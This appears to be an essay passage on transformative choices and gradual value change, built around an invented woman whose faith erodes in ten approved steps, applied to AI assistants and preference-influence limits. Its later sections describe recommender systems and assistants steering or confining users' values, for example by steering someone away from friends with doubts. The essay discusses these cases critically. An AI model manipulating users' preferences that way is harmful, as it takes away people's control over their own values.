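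Callard thinks parenthood usually belongs to a process of this kind. Thomason explains, in a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, that the climactic "let's go for it" moments are "embedded in a longer transformative journey". A woman who decides to try for a child may have spent years looking after her nephews and noticing which families she envied, and she will go on learning to be a mother long after the birth. At each point she only has to judge the next step, not the whole of parenthood from the outside, and she understands more than she did at the last step. But the steps aren't all the same size. She can drop a music class in the third week, but she can't hand back a child, so approaching the decision gradually doesn't make the decision itself gradual.

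*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, objects that Callard's proleptic reasons join a reason the student has, which isn't about the value of music, to one that is about it but isn't yet hers. Callard's aspirants then seem to respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. A simpler account is that most beginners already like something about music and act on the part of its value they can already appreciate. That would make aspiration less mysterious but restrict it to values a person has begun to appreciate. It would cover becoming kinder, since most people already see something good in that, but not becoming Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, since nobody has begun to appreciate the patterns of light that self admires.

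### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes two ways a choice can change who someone is. The change may come from a consequence of the choice, such as the bite in the vampire case, or from the choice itself. Chang doubts that choices of the first kind, which Paul and Ullmann-Margalit discuss, create any difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice.

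Chang's work on hard choices suggests how a choice alone could change someone. Suppose a graduate is torn between law and botany. Each career has its own value, neither is better, and more information wouldn't settle the choice. Chang calls such options "on a par." The graduate then has to decide for herself, and by committing herself to botany she makes it the career worth choosing, rather than discovering that she was a botanist all along.

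According to Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, psychologists have observed that people often come to value what they have chosen more and what they have rejected less, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. A skeptic could say that the botanist is just making herself feel better about an arbitrary choice. Chang could reply that the botanist makes a commitment, while the shift the psychologists describe happens to people whether they mean it to or not. An observer would have trouble telling the commitment from the shift.

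A person can make what Ullmann-Margalit calls a big decision smaller by breaking less sharply with her old life and keeping a way back. Couples live together before they marry, and emigrants rent out their old home for a year before selling it. But someone who takes only small, reversible steps may drift into a life she never decided on. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* contrasts drifting, in which a person is carried along, with making a big decision deliberately. A person taking small steps can also become less willing to turn back without noticing. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that the more people have invested in a failing course of action, the more likely they are to persist with it, even when stopping would be best.

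### Ten small steps

In an invented example, Irene's religious faith has a weight of 100 among the things she cares about. She begins a course of guided reflection with ten steps, each of which will lower that weight by 10. Before each step she is told what the new weight will be, and she agrees if it is within 15 points of the current one. If she refuses, the course ends.

The woman at 100 accepts becoming the woman at 90, who accepts becoming the woman at 80, and so on down to 0. Irene approves every step, but at the start she would have rejected the woman she finally becomes. She would even have rejected the woman at 80, because each 10-point step is within her 15-point limit but two steps together exceed it.

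Irene might therefore refuse the first step if she looked ahead. She would be content to be the woman at 90, but she expects that woman to continue, and she has no more right to forbid that than to forbid a wiser self to leave her church. If her later selves judge each step on its own, she will end at 0. Suppose instead that they all look ahead as carefully as she does. The woman at 10 would still accept 0, so the woman at 20 would refuse to become her, because that would lead to a loss of 20. The woman at 30 could then safely move to 20. If we repeat this reasoning up the scale, the woman at 90 would move to 80 and stop. That would still be a loss of 20 for Irene, which is too much, so she stays at 100. The same tolerance of 15 points can lead her to give up her faith completely or to refuse to move at all, depending on how far ahead she looks.

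Because Irene approved each of the ten steps, none of her successive selves can complain that someone forced her to change. But the course's designers couldn't cite those approvals as the original Irene's authorization of the result. Similarly, if a flat is sublet repeatedly, the tenth occupant has the landlord's permission only if the lease allows subletting. Irene could give the result her authority by declaring at the outset that each later self may decide whether to continue. But she would then be consenting to a procedure whose outcome she can't assess, which is the large authorization that the steps were supposed to make unnecessary.

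A change made this way could still be good. A slaveholder's conviction that other people's suffering matters less than his comfort could also fall from 100 to 0 in ten steps, each of which he approved, and he too would have rejected at the start the man he became.

### Reasons along the way

So far, Irene agrees whenever the new number is close enough to the old one, without asking why the number is falling. Suppose her guide must also give her a reason for each step, and she takes the step only if she finds the reason good.

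Sometimes this solves the problem. The ten reasons might be ten forged documents supporting her church's founding miracle. The guide could have given her the whole file on the first day, and she might have lost her faith when she read it. Her earlier refusal to become the woman at 0 would then have been made without the facts. When the reasons are like these, she can authorize all ten steps because she would have accepted the reasons at the start, and taking them one at a time only makes them easier to absorb.

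But suppose the fourth reason is that Sunday services are dull. The woman at 70, whose faith has already faded, finds them dull, but the original Irene loves them and would regard the boredom as a symptom. From then on, each reason might persuade only someone whom the earlier steps had prepared for it, much as Carlsmith's novel persuades an altruist who would have hated its conclusion on page one. The reasons show that nobody hypnotized Irene, but they give the original Irene no reason to accept the result.

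The music student is an intermediate case. By the tenth week she may be listening for the way a theme returns, which would have meant nothing to her as a beginner. But she knew then that she was missing something, and she asked to be taught. She had already accepted that her ear was a poor judge, so she can treat her new reason for listening as part of what she asked for. Irene, by contrast, never thought of her faith as a defect. If she had begun the course wanting a more *honest* faith, she would have authorized the loss of some certainties, and she might have been glad to finish with a weight of 60. But that wish may not settle whether a faith with a weight of 0 is perfectly honest or gone. Lang notes that people's pictures of who they want to be are often incomplete and sometimes romanticized or contradictory.

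### Who is steering?

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, thinks it is confusing to ask whether a change of values is good in itself, because the change also alters the standard used to judge it. She asks instead whether the change came about in a legitimate way. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution works rather than whether its decisions are good.

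In three of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Ammann judges each change by how far the person directed it and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change meets these criteria and Elsa's doesn't. Finley's case is unclear because nobody coerced them, but they had no inkling of the music's value and the system's owner was mainly trying to make money. Ammann calls the account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education.

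Irene's ten approvals don't meet these criteria on their own. She was closer to Finley, or even Elsa, if her guide chose topics to wear her down and each session left her anxious for the next, and closer to Daniel if she could take a month off and talk to her priest. But being able to stop helps only if a person can tell when she should. As Irene's faith fades, she may also lose her sense of what it was like. At 30, she remembers getting up early to pray but can no longer recover why it seemed worthwhile. She may then be as badly placed to judge a return to her old life as Paul thinks people are to judge a new one.

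One reader objected that some good changes can't be interrupted, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. A person might approve of such a change both now and after much more reflection. Ammann agreed that insisting on legitimacy has a drawback, since it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless the process allowed people to back out. But she thinks giving up the requirement would risk much worse outcomes, and she doubts there is always one coherent extrapolated self whose approval could replace it.

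Ammann thinks blocking legitimate change can also do serious harm. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing new values would take away their freedom to shape their own lives. People have been wrong about what is valuable many times, which is another reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

This harm can occur even if nobody forbids anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit measures narrow what people notice. Students and teachers who concentrate on grade averages may stop noticing what the averages leave out, such as curiosity or wisdom. Ammann expects advanced AI to make this worse. She imagines George asking an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only the values he already has, he may never find a hobby that would have given him a new value. By the same reasoning, an assistant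 that kept Irene's faith at 100 by steering her away from every friend with doubts would wrong her, even if she never noticed.

### An assistant for people who change

Ammann's distinction would be very useful to anyone designing an assistant, but it is hard to apply. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, explains why an assistant can't avoid the problem by following its user's better-informed preferences. If her preferences change through drift, a deliberate choice or a transformation, the new ones need not be better informed than the old. If the assistant averages over her past, present and future selves, it again has to decide how much weight to give each, and it overlooks that they are one person with one life to run. The assistant would need a test to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious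 how to draw the line.

They suggest training the system to be a good assistant, by standards that society would have to agree on, instead of targeting preferences. A good assistant wouldn't assume it knew a person's values. If she faced a hard choice, like the one between law and botany, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which was better. It would let her values grow without manipulating or confining them. This is a sensible description of the job, but the difficulty returns when the assistant has to decide whether Irene's fading faith is growth.

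Lang addresses that decision more directly, describing an advisor that models both the user as she is and the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. Suppose an aspiring vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat her host is serving. The advisor reminds her of her aspiration, and she says it isn't hers. The advisor may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her mind, or she may be giving in to temptation and calling it a change of mind. If the advisor always accepts her answer, it will excuse every lapse, but if it never does, it will hold her to values she has outgrown. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

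The proposed solution is for the advisor and the user to reason together. Either may challenge the other, and both have to explain themselves. The user makes the decisions, but the advisor can decline to revise its picture of her until she explains the change. By default, the advisor supports the outlook she endorses on reflection, but that default has to remain open to challenge. Huckleberry Finn sincerely believed it was wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but helped him anyway, and an advisor that always backed Huck's considered opinion would have told him to turn Jim in.

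Lang would have the advisor demand more explanation for a change that is sudden, large and poorly motivated than for one that is small and well motivated. This should catch a user who renounces her religion overnight after a bad week. But the advisor would demand much less explanation from Irene, who never reports a change of more than 10 points. To notice her overall change, it would have to add up the small changes and compare the total with where she began. A machine would be good at this, since it can store her exact words from the first day, and Lang does want it to compare her behavior over time. But it would still have to decide how large the total should be before it raises the matter.

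The proposal is conceptual, and Lang reports no trial of it. Lang does cite a study of imitation, in which readers ranging from undergraduates to specialists couldn't reliably distinguish the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a language model trained on his work. But an ordinary user hasn't written nearly as much about what she thinks as Dennett had, and the advisor would have to work out whether she had changed her mind or lost her nerve. Lang also warns that people tend to trust machines too much. A user who believes a mistaken description of herself may start to conform to it.

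### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran, in their workshop paper from January 2026, propose limiting how far an AI system may move a person's preferences. At each time *t*, they compare her expected preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If G(t) is the distance between the two, the system must satisfy two conditions:

- G(t) ≤ δ at every time t
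- G(0) + G(1) + … + G(T) ≤ B

Here δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time, and B is a budget for the whole period. Suppose Irene's faith would have stayed at 100 without the course. The gaps are then 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and they add up to 550. With δ set at 15, the system may take the first step but not the second. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula measures each gap from the baseline and not from the previous step, so δ also limits how far the system can take her, however slowly it goes. Irene did not make that comparison with the baseline when she approved the ten steps.

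The result depends heavily on the baseline. If Irene's faith would have fallen by 5 points a step anyway, the gaps are 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the limit stops the system at the fourth step. Nobody can observe how her faith would have developed without the course, so the designers would have to estimate it. They would also have to choose the right comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be the influence of a human tutor, and they concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for someone whose preferences already involve addiction, violence or discrimination. That baseline would protect the slaveholder's values as much as Irene's faith.

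The budget is one of five constraints. The system also mustn't add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, or create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments. When her preferences are unclear, it should keep her options open. Finally, she should endorse what happened, given the preferences she has at the end. Irene's case would pass this last test easily, because the woman at 0 has no objection to being there. The paper is a formal sketch with no experiment, and it leaves the measure of distance, the baseline and the sizes of both limits for later work.

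### Going there and being told

Instead of taking the steps, a person might ask a machine to compute where they lead. This would save time, and some idealizing changes would require it, because CEV involves more thinking than fits into a human life. But it would leave out the person's own work, which Callard considers essential. Although an aspirant needs teachers and encouragement, Callard says that becoming a music lover is "not work someone can do for or to you." A machine could predict that the student would adore string quartets after ten years of listening, and that might be a good reason for her to enroll. But if it filled her evenings with quartets because her future self would want them, she would be sitting through music she didn't yet like.

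The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raises a similar objection. Lang quotes him as saying that a personalized AI "seeks to predict what the agent must decide." If law and botany are on a par for Chang's graduate, the AI might predict with 90 percent accuracy that she will commit herself to botany. But only her commitment would make botany the career to choose, and she hasn't made it yet. Lang thinks the objection works against advisors that dictate to their users but not against those that reason with them.

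Even if a predictive model were accurate enough to include the student's practice, her boredom and her arguments with her teacher, the real student would understand the quartets no better than before, because only the simulated student would have done the work.

A forecast can help someone who is taking the steps herself. If Irene knew that people who begin the course at 100 usually finish near 0, she could refuse it, or she could agree to it and ask a friend to read her first diary entry back to her after every third step. But a person who can foresee the outcome, like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, can reject moral growth as easily as manipulation.

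Irene's ten approvals didn't pass her original authority on to the woman she became. In ordinary life, this rarely matters. A woman of sixty doesn't need permission from her twenty-year-old self, who might have been appalled by her, because the life is now hers to run and the twenty-year-old no longer has to live it. But if a machine computed the woman at 0 and let her decide for the Irene who still goes to church, that Irene would have to live with decisions she has never agreed to.
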